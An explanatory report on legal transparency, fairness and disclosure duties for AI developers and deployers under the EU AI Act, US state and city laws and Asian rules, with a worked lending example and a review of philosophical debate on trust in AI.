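# Transparency, fairness and interpretability requirements for AI developers and deployers

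## What is required, and of whom

Governments in Europe, North America and Asia now place legal duties on the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and on the organisations that use them. Some duties require them to tell people that a system is AI, publish what went into it or give reasons for its decisions. Others concern discrimination. Lawmakers usually justify both kinds by appealing to trust. In *AI Act*, its overview of the EU's main AI statute, the European Commission promises rules that let Europeans trust what AI has to offer. It says rules are needed because people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit.

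Most of this law is recent, and much of it does not apply yet. The AI Act dates from 2024 and will not apply in full until August 2028. Two American states' rules on automated decisions start to apply on 1 January 2027.

### A bank, a model and an applicant

Suppose a software company trains a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay. A bank buys the model and uses it to assess loan applications. A baker applies for a loan, the model gives her a low score, and the bank turns her down. The software company is the developer, the bank is the deployer, and the baker is the affected person. She has no contract with the software company and probably does not know its name.

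EU law calls the developer a "provider", and whether an organisation is one depends on what it does with the system, whatever its line of business. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces the AI Act's definition, which covers anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A bank that commissions a lending model and runs it under its own brand is therefore both a provider and a deployer. There can also be more than one developer. If a software company builds its product on another firm's large language model, that other firm has its own duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks.

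AI developers and deployers have four kinds of duty. The first is to tell people that AI is in use, as when a bank informs applicants that a model helps to decide or a website labels a picture as machine-made. The second is to document the model, which requires the developer to record what data it used, how it designed and tested the model, and where the model performs badly. The third is to explain individual cases, such as why an applicant got a particular score. The fourth is to treat people fairly, which disclosure and documentation cannot achieve by themselves. A bank must avoid disadvantaging applicants because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, and some laws require it to test whether it does. Interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, appears in these laws mostly as a means of explaining decisions.

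Information about the lending model can go to three audiences, and what is useful to one may be useless to another. The baker needs a short, plain explanation she can act on, for instance by correcting an error in her records. A regulator needs test results and technical files, and can often compel a company to hand over material it would never publish. The public, including journalists, researchers and rival firms, sees only what developers publish, and developers have commercial reasons to publish little.

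Companies along the chain also depend on one another to meet their duties. If the software company doesn't tell the bank which features drive the score, the bank has little to tell the baker. Legislators in Colorado, one of the two states with rules about to take effect, expected disputes over who is to blame. According to *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the state's act, the act specifies how to divide fault between developers and deployers when someone sues over unlawful discrimination, but it creates no new right to sue.

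### Where "trustworthy AI" comes from

The phrase owes its place in EU law mainly to a set of ethics guidelines dated 8 April 2019. Their author was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that the Commission had appointed. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) give the group's starting point: trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The group then set out four principles, which the European Audiovisual Observatory lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". Seven more concrete requirements follow:

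- oversight by people, who keep control of the system
- safety, and resilience against faults and tampering
- respect for privacy, and sound handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, which takes in diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

As paraphrased in *Recital 27* of the AI Act, transparency on this list covers traceability and explainability, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of its capabilities and limits, and informing affected persons of their rights. Fairness covers equal access, the inclusion of diverse people in development, and the avoidance of discriminatory effects and of biases that EU or national law already prohibits. The clause on prohibited biases therefore adds no new standard of discrimination.

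The AI Act draws on the guidelines in its recitals, the numbered statements of reasons that come before a statute's articles and help courts interpret them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 7*, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 describes the seven items as non-binding principles that designers should apply where possible and that should form the basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Only the articles are legally binding, and they turn several of the seven into duties for high-risk systems, including data governance, documentation and human oversight. No comparable article for high-risk systems covers societal and environmental well-being, which remains largely a matter for voluntary codes.

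In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the philosopher Ferrario (2026) writes that trustworthiness is a contested notion, but that AI regulation has widely adopted one version of it, in which a system deserves trust if it keeps to a set of commitments tied to its intended use, such as accuracy or bias safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 with a similar list. Its characteristics of a trustworthy system include accountability, transparency, explainability and fairness.

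### The main laws

The laws below differ in whom they bind as much as in what they require. New York City's law binds only deployers. California's statutes on training data and on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) bind only developers, so neither would entitle the baker to an explanation of why she was refused.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
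|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of AI in the EU | Tell, document, explain and guard against bias; heaviest for high-risk systems | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that materially influence consequential decisions | Notice before use; account of an adverse decision; correction of data; human review | 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation |
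| California regulations on automated decisions | Businesses above set size thresholds that let software replace human decisions | Notice before use; access to information about the decision; opt-out or human appeal | 1 January 2027 | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Public summary of training data | 1 January 2026 | None in the statute itself |
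| California SB 53 (frontier models) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York City Local Law 144 (hiring) | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Yearly independent bias audit; published results; notice to candidates | Enforcement from 5 July 2023 | $1,500 per violation |
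| South Korea AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer products built on it | Notice of AI use; labels on generated content; risk management and explanation for high-impact systems | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China's labelling measures | Services that generate content and platforms that distribute it | Visible labels and machine-readable marks on AI-made content | 1 September 2025 | None of their own; penalties come from other laws |

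Maximum fines under Article 99 of the EU AI Act depend on the size of the company. A large company can be fined up to a fixed sum or a percentage of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion that breached its duties as a deployer would risk a fine of up to €60 million, which is 3% of its turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a lender with a turnover of €10 million would risk up to €300,000 for the same breach. The limit for giving authorities false or incomplete information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1%. National authorities handle most of these cases. The European Commission itself fines developers of general-purpose models, and Article 101 caps those fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

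The Colorado figure of $20,000 per violation comes from GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. That is a small sum for a bank, but the total could grow quickly if a court counted each applicant as a separate violation. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if it can be fixed.

Colorado's rules apply more widely than California's, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Both states cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but Colorado also covers insurance and essential government services. California's regulations apply only to businesses already covered by the state's privacy law, which are those that have roughly $28 million or more in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year,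 or earn over half their revenue by selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

The larger difference between California and Colorado is how much the software must contribute to a decision before the law applies. Suppose the bank's model only recommends, and a loan officer makes the final decision. California's regulations apply only where a business uses the output to decide without human involvement, so they don't cover the bank if the officer knows how to interpret the score, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the outcome. Colorado's law still covers the bank, because it includes tools that guide or assist a decision, provided the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. Coverage in California therefore depends largely on whether the officer's review is real. The bank has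 an incentive to say it is, and an applicant has little means of checking.

### The European timetable

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses, places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and places lighter transparency duties on chatbots and generators of synthetic content. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which includes credit scoring and recruitment. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product.

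The Act was to apply in large part from 2 August 2026, and to high-risk systems in regulated products from a year later. Weeks before the first of those dates, legislators amended it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing with an October 2026 update, says the amendment was adopted on 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, the authoritative record, shows that the Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the Regulation on 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

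With the amendment, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs as follows:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff
- 2 August 2025: duties on developers of general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: most remaining rules, including the transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content, and the start of enforcement
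- 2 December 2026: new bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and the end of a four-month grace period for marking the output of content generators already on the market
- 2 December 2027: duties for the listed high-risk uses
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products

As of December 2026, EU law requires a company to mark synthetic images, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind the bank or its supplier. If the bank refuses the baker today, she has to rely on older data-protection and anti-discrimination law.

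The Commission had proposed the delay because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for writing harmonised technical standards, which give developers the easiest way to show compliance. According to the Regulation's recitals, member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

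In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and expects too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment did not fix this. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. This seems right for the bank, whose supplier will face nearly the same duties as before, sixteen months later. Other parts of the amendment did change the substance of the Act. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software serving only convenience or efficiency no longer makes a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. It moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope and into sector-specific rules. It also softened the literacy duty, so that companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

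The Act largely exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the amending Regulation's recitals, once a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before that date, it may keep selling further units without any of the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, a bank could buy an identical one in 2029 and neither of them would owe the baker anything under the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Someone who supports the duties can therefore make the opposite complaint to Raposo's, that each month of delay increases the number of exempt systems.

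How many systems stay exempt depends on what counts as a significant change, and developers retrain models often. Ferrario discusses a closely related test in the Act, the "substantial modification" that triggers a fresh assessment, using the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the developer retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains itself. Accuracy holds steady. The developer insists it is the same system, but many of the clinicians consider it a new one that needs full reassessment. By Ferrario's criteria, the clinicians have the better case unless the developer had provided for such changes in advance, because the system's commitments have changed even though its task has not. The same dispute would arise over a lender's model that its developer retrains every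 quarter, and the outcome would decide whether the model keeps its exemption.

### The conflict between Washington and the states

Many of the requirements in the table come from states and cities because the United States has no general federal AI statute. The Trump administration regards many of these state and local laws as an obstacle. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially overriding state AI laws, and it established an AI Litigation Task Force. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, groups the order with a National AI Legislative Framework that the administration issued in March 2026. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do so.

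The first test came in Colorado, whose original AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination and was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued to block the law, arguing that it was unconstitutionally vague and violated the First Amendment by requiring outputs that fit the state's preferred views. The Justice Department joined the case later that month. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this was apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. The department argues that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause because a company that must even out results between groups will have to discriminate by race or sex to do so. On 14 May Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced the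 2024 law with what the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes as a narrower framework focused on transparency. The new law keeps the duties to disclose and explain, but it is less clear how much of it is still open to the equal-protection challenge.

As of December 2026, Colorado's new law has been enacted, but its enforcement depends on the lawsuit. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the old law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that the order prevents enforcement over any violation up to the fourteenth day after that ruling. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the attorney general's agreement not to enforce the law extends to any replacement, including SB 26-189, and that xAI has 28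 days to file its request once the state's implementing rules are final. The Colorado Attorney General must adopt those rules before 1 January 2027. If they become final at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to file. In the law's first weeks, a bank will still have to give applicants the required notice, but state officials will not yet be able to penalise it for failing to do so.

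## Trust, trustworthiness and how requirements are meant to produce them

The AI Act uses "trust" and related words more than 20 times (Ho and Caals, 2024, *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*) but defines none of them. Without a definition, it is hard to say whether a law has produced trust, or whether producing it would be good.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

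Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or organisation when doing so could harm them. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make the system or organisation deserve that reliance, whether or not anyone relies on it. Reliance is behaviour, and it can occur without trust. A loan officer who approves applications because the bank's model scores them highly is relying on the model, even if the officer distrusts it and uses it only because bank policy requires it.

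Under this definition, trust is at issue only when someone could be harmed. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses credit scoring as an example. The loan officer risks lending to a highly rated borrower who defaults, and the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, meaning that it goes to the trustworthy. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and lost them. Some British and German parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles. More trust would have helped those parents but ruined more investors, so it is not always better, though politicians and pollsters often talk as if it were. Governments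 cannot create trust directly, because people decide for themselves whether to give it. They can try to make firms more trustworthy and to give people evidence for telling good firms from bad ones.

Suppose ten lending systems are on the market and eight of them are sound. People cannot tell them apart and accept each one 60% of the time. A regulator then introduces a certificate, all ten developers obtain it, and acceptance of every system rises to 80%. The table compares this certificate with a stricter one that raises acceptance of the sound systems to 90% and lowers acceptance of the bad ones to 10%. The table assumes 100 people consider each system.

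| | No certificate | Certificate for all ten | Certificate that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances of the eight sound systems (out of 800) | 480 | 640 | 720 |
| Acceptances of the two bad systems (out of 200) | 120 | 160 | 20 |
| Share of acceptances that are well placed | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Overall acceptance | 60% | 80% | 74% |

The certificate for all ten raises mistaken acceptances from 120 to 160 and doesn't help people choose between systems. The share of well-placed acceptances stays at 80%, the same as if people picked at random. People might still gain overall, since 160 more accept a sound system and only 40 more accept a bad one, but they lose if the harm from accepting a bad system is more than four times the benefit of accepting a sound one. An advertising campaign could have had the same effect. Only the stricter certificate helps people decide which systems to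 trust, and it produces less acceptance overall, 74% rather than 80%. A government that judged certificates by the average level of trust would therefore wrongly prefer the certificate for all ten.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's quality would change people's trust. They propose testing for this by measuring users' trust, deliberately making the model worse, and measuring again. If trust stays the same, it rests on something else, such as a polished screen design. By this definition, someone can have unwarranted trust in a sound system, because they would have trusted it even if it were unsound. They come to no harm this time, but may well trust the next system for the same bad reason.

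### Whether people can trust a machine

The EU's expert group wanted people to trust the AI technology itself, the people and organisations behind it, and the wider arrangements in which they use it. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the technology does not belong on this list.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what one is counting on them to do. The affective account adds a belief in their goodwill, and the normative account adds a belief that they will act as they ought to. AI has no feelings and nobody can hold it responsible, so it can satisfy only the rational account. Ryan says that this account describes reliance rather than trust, because it ignores motives and leaves no room for betrayal. A car that breaks down may annoy its owner, but it has not betrayed anyone.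 Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing what the other will do. People don't need to rely on such trust with software, because engineers can measure how likely it is to perform its task. Her priority is holding developers accountable, so she wants them to log who wrote which code and why, test their software before release, monitor it afterwards, and bear liability for damage unless they can prove that they took such care. Some object that AI is too complex for this, but she replies that societies have held banks and governments accountable for centuries, even though the brains of the people in them are far harder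 to inspect than software.

Jacovi and colleagues defend a thinner notion of trust that can apply to machines, building on the idea of trust as commitment that also underlies Ferrario's account of the AI Act. In their view, trusting a model means believing that it will keep a particular "contract" and accepting the risk that it won't. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The contract has to be explicit, because a lending model may be trustworthy for predicting defaults but not for treating applicants from different ethnic groups fairly. Another reply to Ryan comes from the philosophers Simion and Kelp, whose view *Beyond the algorithm* describes. They hold that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an AI system can have obligations that derive from its function. On this view, goodwill strengthens trustworthiness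 but is not necessary for it.

The disagreement matters less for the law than it may seem, because a contract in Jacovi and colleagues' sense implies an obligation on the developer, and the AI Act fines companies, not models. Ryan's objection is stronger against the slogan "trustworthy AI", which could lead the baker to blame or credit the software for choices that a bank made. It seems reasonable to speak of trusting a system as long as we can say what it is supposed to do and who is responsible if it fails.

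### The argument from requirements to trust

If trust should follow trustworthiness, a disclosure law has to do more than reassure people. The argument that such laws produce well-placed trust has five premises:

1. Firms comply, and what they disclose is true.
2. Someone who receives the disclosure can understand it.
3. That person can act on it, by choosing another firm, contesting a decision, suing or imposing a penalty.
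4. Such action leads firms to improve their systems.
5. People's trust follows the improvement.

In the baker's case, the bank truthfully tells her that the model marked her down for a missed payment. She understands this, sees that the payment was not hers, and has the record corrected. After enough such corrections, the bank and the software company fix the way they match records to people. Applicants notice that the bank makes fewer mistakes and become more willing to apply.

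The argument needs all five premises to hold. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold together in about one case in three. Fairness duties rely on fewer premises. A rule against disadvantaging applicants by race applies directly to the lending model, so it enters the argument at the fourth premise, and the baker can benefit without reading or disputing anything. Such a rule still works only if the bank complies, and somebody has to check that it does.

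O'Neill similarly distinguishes two functions of accountability. Audits, inspections and reporting duties give institutions an incentive to behave well, and they give outsiders evidence about whom to trust. A system of accountability can do one without the other. For example, requiring a technical file that only a regulator reads might improve the bank's model a great deal without giving the baker any information.

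### Whether disclosures are true and anyone can use them

A company that must explain itself has a reason to give whatever account sounds best. O'Neill warned in *Trust and Transparency*, one of her BBC Reith Lectures, that openness destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the result can be worse when experts are unwilling or unable to deceive, because they may limit themselves to reasons the public can follow and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise. An experienced loan officer might see promise in a baker's plans but, unable to justify that judgment to an outsider, refuse her a loan.

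Secrecy does not prevent deception, however. A bank that publishes nothing can mislead applicants at even less risk, whereas a regulator can check a published statement and punish the bank if it is false. This reply does not answer Nguyen's objection, because the cautious loan officer is not lying. But the objection applies to a lending model only if the developer gives up accuracy to make the reasons for its decisions easy to state.

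A true disclosure is useless to someone who cannot understand it. O'Neill gives the example of medical consent forms, which are often incomprehensible to the patients who sign them. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient might have trusted the doctor more after a simple and honest conversation. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more generally that mandated disclosure usually fails, because people meet far more disclosures than they could read and lack the background to interpret most of them. Shortening one form would still leave people with too many to read.

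*Seeing without knowing*, by Ananny and Crawford, criticises the assumption that people who can see an algorithmic system can also know how it works and govern it. The baker, or even a programmer, could not learn from the lending model's code where the bank's data came from or how much weight loan officers give to the score. A company can also release so much material that nobody finds the part that matters.

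Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, respond to such difficulties by redefining transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as job candidate, recruiter or auditor. A system is transparent to people in a role to the degree that it can answer the questions they legitimately need to ask. To apply the definition, the researchers map how information flows through the whole decision process, including the human parts, list each role's questions, and classify each question as answerable, partly answerable or blocked.

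The researchers tested the method on a recruitment tool that a municipality was planning to introduce. The software interviews candidates and scores their answers. The researchers compared three ways of using it, from lightest to fullest. In the first, it only filters out candidates who lack mandatory qualifications, and staff assess everyone else. In the second, its scores replace those that recruiters and hiring managers used to give independently, but staff still meet to draw up the shortlist. In the third, it ranks the candidates, and staff consider only those above a cut-off. A recruiter who asks whether a particular candidate meets the criteria can get an answer in the first case and a partial answer in the second. In the third, the recruiter cannot pursue the question for any candidate below the cut-off. Because the software is the same in all three cases, documentation of the software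 alone could not have revealed this difference.

The assessment also found that outsourced human scorers sometimes scored candidates in place of the AI without the tool's users being told, and that staff made some decisions in informal meetings that left few records. The developer then had to disclose which candidates humans had scored, and the municipality began to log informal decisions. Some of the gaps predated the AI. Under the existing process, an HR manager could not reconstruct from the records how staff had reached a decision. The intermediate version would have made this partly possible.

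The definition improves on treating transparency as a quantity of published material, although the evidence comes from a single case. Brännström and colleagues set aside whether people would understand the answers, so a system could meet their definition and still leave the baker confused. Someone also has to decide which questions are legitimate. A bank can easily tell the baker whether it refused her, but telling her what would have changed the result is much harder.

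Even if the baker understands the answer, going to another bank achieves little if the other banks use the same model. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) point out in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that people often have no alternative at all in public services. The baker may also be unable to sue under the disclosure law, since Colorado leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Exposure also has little effect on companies that do not fear it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, whose industry has so far withstood calls for transparency. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience.

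Disclosure sometimes works, and *Full Disclosure* (2007), by the political scientist Archon Fung, the policy researcher Mary Graham and the economist David Weil, sets out the conditions. People have to be able to use the information in decisions they already make, and companies have to notice the change in behaviour and respond to it. The hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County display meet both conditions, because diners see the grade before sitting down and can easily eat elsewhere, and owners know this. By contrast, an explanation of a refused loan arrives after the decision, and the applicant cannot compare it with what other banks would have said.

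People affected by an AI system can benefit from a disclosure they don't understand, because a regulator, a journalist or a consumer group can read the technical file and publish a verdict they can use. Laux and colleagues therefore see a need for impartial intermediaries. Relying on intermediaries is probably the best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, whose argument is strongest against forms addressed to ordinary consumers. Part of the problem remains, however, because people then have to judge whether the intermediary is trustworthy.

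### Whether firms improve their systems

Firms may respond to pressure by improving whatever outsiders measure. O'Neill describes schools whose assessment system distorted the education it was supposed to measure, and professionals who focus on ticking boxes instead of on the patient. A bank that wants fewer complaints could write more soothing refusal letters instead of correcting its model. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites the political scientists March and Olsen's finding that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. A bank might therefore lend less to anyone with an unusual history, including people who would have repaid.

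Fairness duties reduce this problem because they specify a result, but a bank can still tune its model to satisfy one measure of fairness while doing badly on another.

Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal equates a system's trustworthiness with the acceptability of its risks and leaves most judgments of acceptability to developers, who want to sell the system. The adopted Act still requires the remaining risks of a high-risk system to be acceptable. A developer might reasonably accept a model that refuses one good applicant in fifty, but the baker may disagree if she is that applicant. Laux and colleagues also reject declaring a complex system trustworthy before it goes on the market. They think trustworthiness has to be maintained through repeated controls, communication and accountability, which must cover the institution that uses the system as well as the technology.

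Ho and Caals read the Act more favourably. No bank customer or hospital patient can investigate every system they meet, so a society that uses AI widely has to divide up the work of checking it. Ho and Caals argue that the Act does this by distributing tasks among developers, deployers, users, national authorities and EU bodies, and that its requirements serve as proxies for trustworthiness that people can rely on when they cannot examine a system themselves. The Act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which partly answers the complaint about one-off approval.

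Ho and Caals are right that people need proxies, but a proxy helps the baker only if sound systems usually meet it and bad ones usually fail it, as with the stricter certificate in the example above. Whether the Act's requirements distinguish sound systems from bad ones is an empirical question, and nobody can answer it for high-risk systems until the duties have applied for some time.

### Whether trust follows

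O'Neill observed that by 2009 institutions had gone through two or three decades of tighter accountability, and polls generally showed that public trust in them had fallen. She attributes the fall partly to real malpractice and incompetence, and partly to accountability systems that gave the public no usable evidence. This does not prove that accountability reduces trust. Trust might have fallen further without it, and stricter inspection may have exposed scandals. Cranefield and Oren cite research with the opposite finding, that accountability improves an organisation's performance, which increases trust.

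Laux and colleagues reviewed studies of trust in public institutions' use of AI. They found little direct evidence on AI, and none of the studies in their empirical sample had EU citizens as participants. The effects of transparency were ambiguous. In one experiment, participants weighed forecasts of geopolitical events and of reoffending, and the algorithm's transparency made little difference to their trust, though they seemed to prefer that a trained person take part in the decision. In a design workshop, however, citizens asked for transparency and explanations. People may want a disclosure and think they have a right to it without trusting the system more once they have it.

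The preference for human involvement can lead to misplaced trust. Laux and colleagues warn that telling people a human is in the loop could raise trust even if that human has almost no effect on the outcome. A bank could exploit this by having an officer sign off every score without reading it. Conversely, a disclosure that reduces trust may be serving its purpose. If the bank publishes test results showing that its model performs badly for self-employed applicants, the baker ought to trust the model less.

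In surveys, many people say they expect regulation to reassure them about AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022–23. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems.

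These are good evidence that regulation would be popular, but weaker evidence that it would increase trust, because people who say that laws would make them more comfortable are predicting their reaction to laws that the question does not describe. The questions are also very general. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Someone who generally trusts doctors can still have good reason to distrust a particular one. Similarly, we cannot infer from a person's general willingness to trust AI whether they would accept a particular bank's lending model, or whether they would be right to. O'Neill would prefer research on whether specific forms of accountability make institutions behave better, although she concedes that this is far more difficult than polling.

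## Telling people that AI is in use

A company can tell people that AI is in use with a notice about an interaction or a label on a piece of content. For example, a bank might state at the top of its website's chat window that a machine will answer, and put an icon on an advertisement to show that AI made the customer pictured in it. Many files also carry a machine-readable mark, which software can detect but people cannot see. DLA Piper (2026) likewise distinguishes marking, which makes artificial origin detectable, from labelling, which informs the viewer directly.

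The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that telling people they are talking to a machine helps them avoid relying on it too much and "calibrate their trust". The Commission's page about the related code of practice says that signing the code shows that a company intends to promote public trust in AI. These aims can conflict, because a disclosure that helps people calibrate their trust may lead them to trust AI less.

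### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 places two duties on developers and two on deployers. All four have applied since 2 August 2026, with a short grace period for older content generators.

Developers must design any system that converses with people so that users learn, by the start of the exchange, that they are dealing with AI. This covers chatbots, voice assistants, companion robots, and agents that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating. An agent that writes to a stranger must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". One prominent notice usually suffices, but the Commission expects repeated reminders where people are easily misled or may form attachments, such as when a system gives financial advice, talks with children or acts as a companion.

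No notice is needed if it is obvious that the system is an AI, or if the law authorises its use against crime. The Commission reads the first exception narrowly. It covers a coding assistant that only professional programmers can use, but not a helpdesk chatbot open to the public. Notice is also required for a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public.

The baker will therefore learn that the bank's chatbot is a machine. Article 50 does not entitle her to be told that a model scores her application, because she never interacts with that model directly. Other rules cover notices about decisions.

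Developers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in machine-readable form and provide a way to detect it. They do not have to mark standard edits or changes that leave the substance alone, and authorised crime-fighting is again exempt. For example, they must mark a face swap or a summary of an article, but not a red-eye correction or a translation. The guidelines also exclude source code, very short outputs such as captions, and messages that only machines read.

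Developers whose generators were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That period has now expired (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The extension did not cover chatbot notices, so an older product that both converses and generates images had to identify itself as AI from August. Unlike older high-risk systems, older generators have no lasting exemption, but developers need not mark what their systems produced before August.

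Deployers must inform people exposed to a system that uses biometric data to infer their emotions or sort them into categories. A museum that estimates visitors' ages from their faces could do this with a sign at each entrance. Article 50 does not require the museum to explain why it wants the information, though data-protection law may. Uses that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. Giving notice does not make an unlawful system lawful, and the Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

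Deployers must also visibly label deepfakes, and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. A synthetic video of a politician giving a speech is a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that does not spoil them. Text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, though a quick grammar check doesn't count as review. Authorised crime-fighting is exempt here too.

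Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* warns against overstating the reach of Article 50, which does not require all AI-generated content to be labelled. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media does not have to label it. A platform that merely hosts the deepfake does not have to label it under the AI Act either, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing marks and labels. People will therefore still see much AI-generated content without a visible label, even if every company obeys the law.

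### The code of practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but does not specify a method. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice to fill this gap, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that view a day later. The Commission's guidelines followed on 20 July. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

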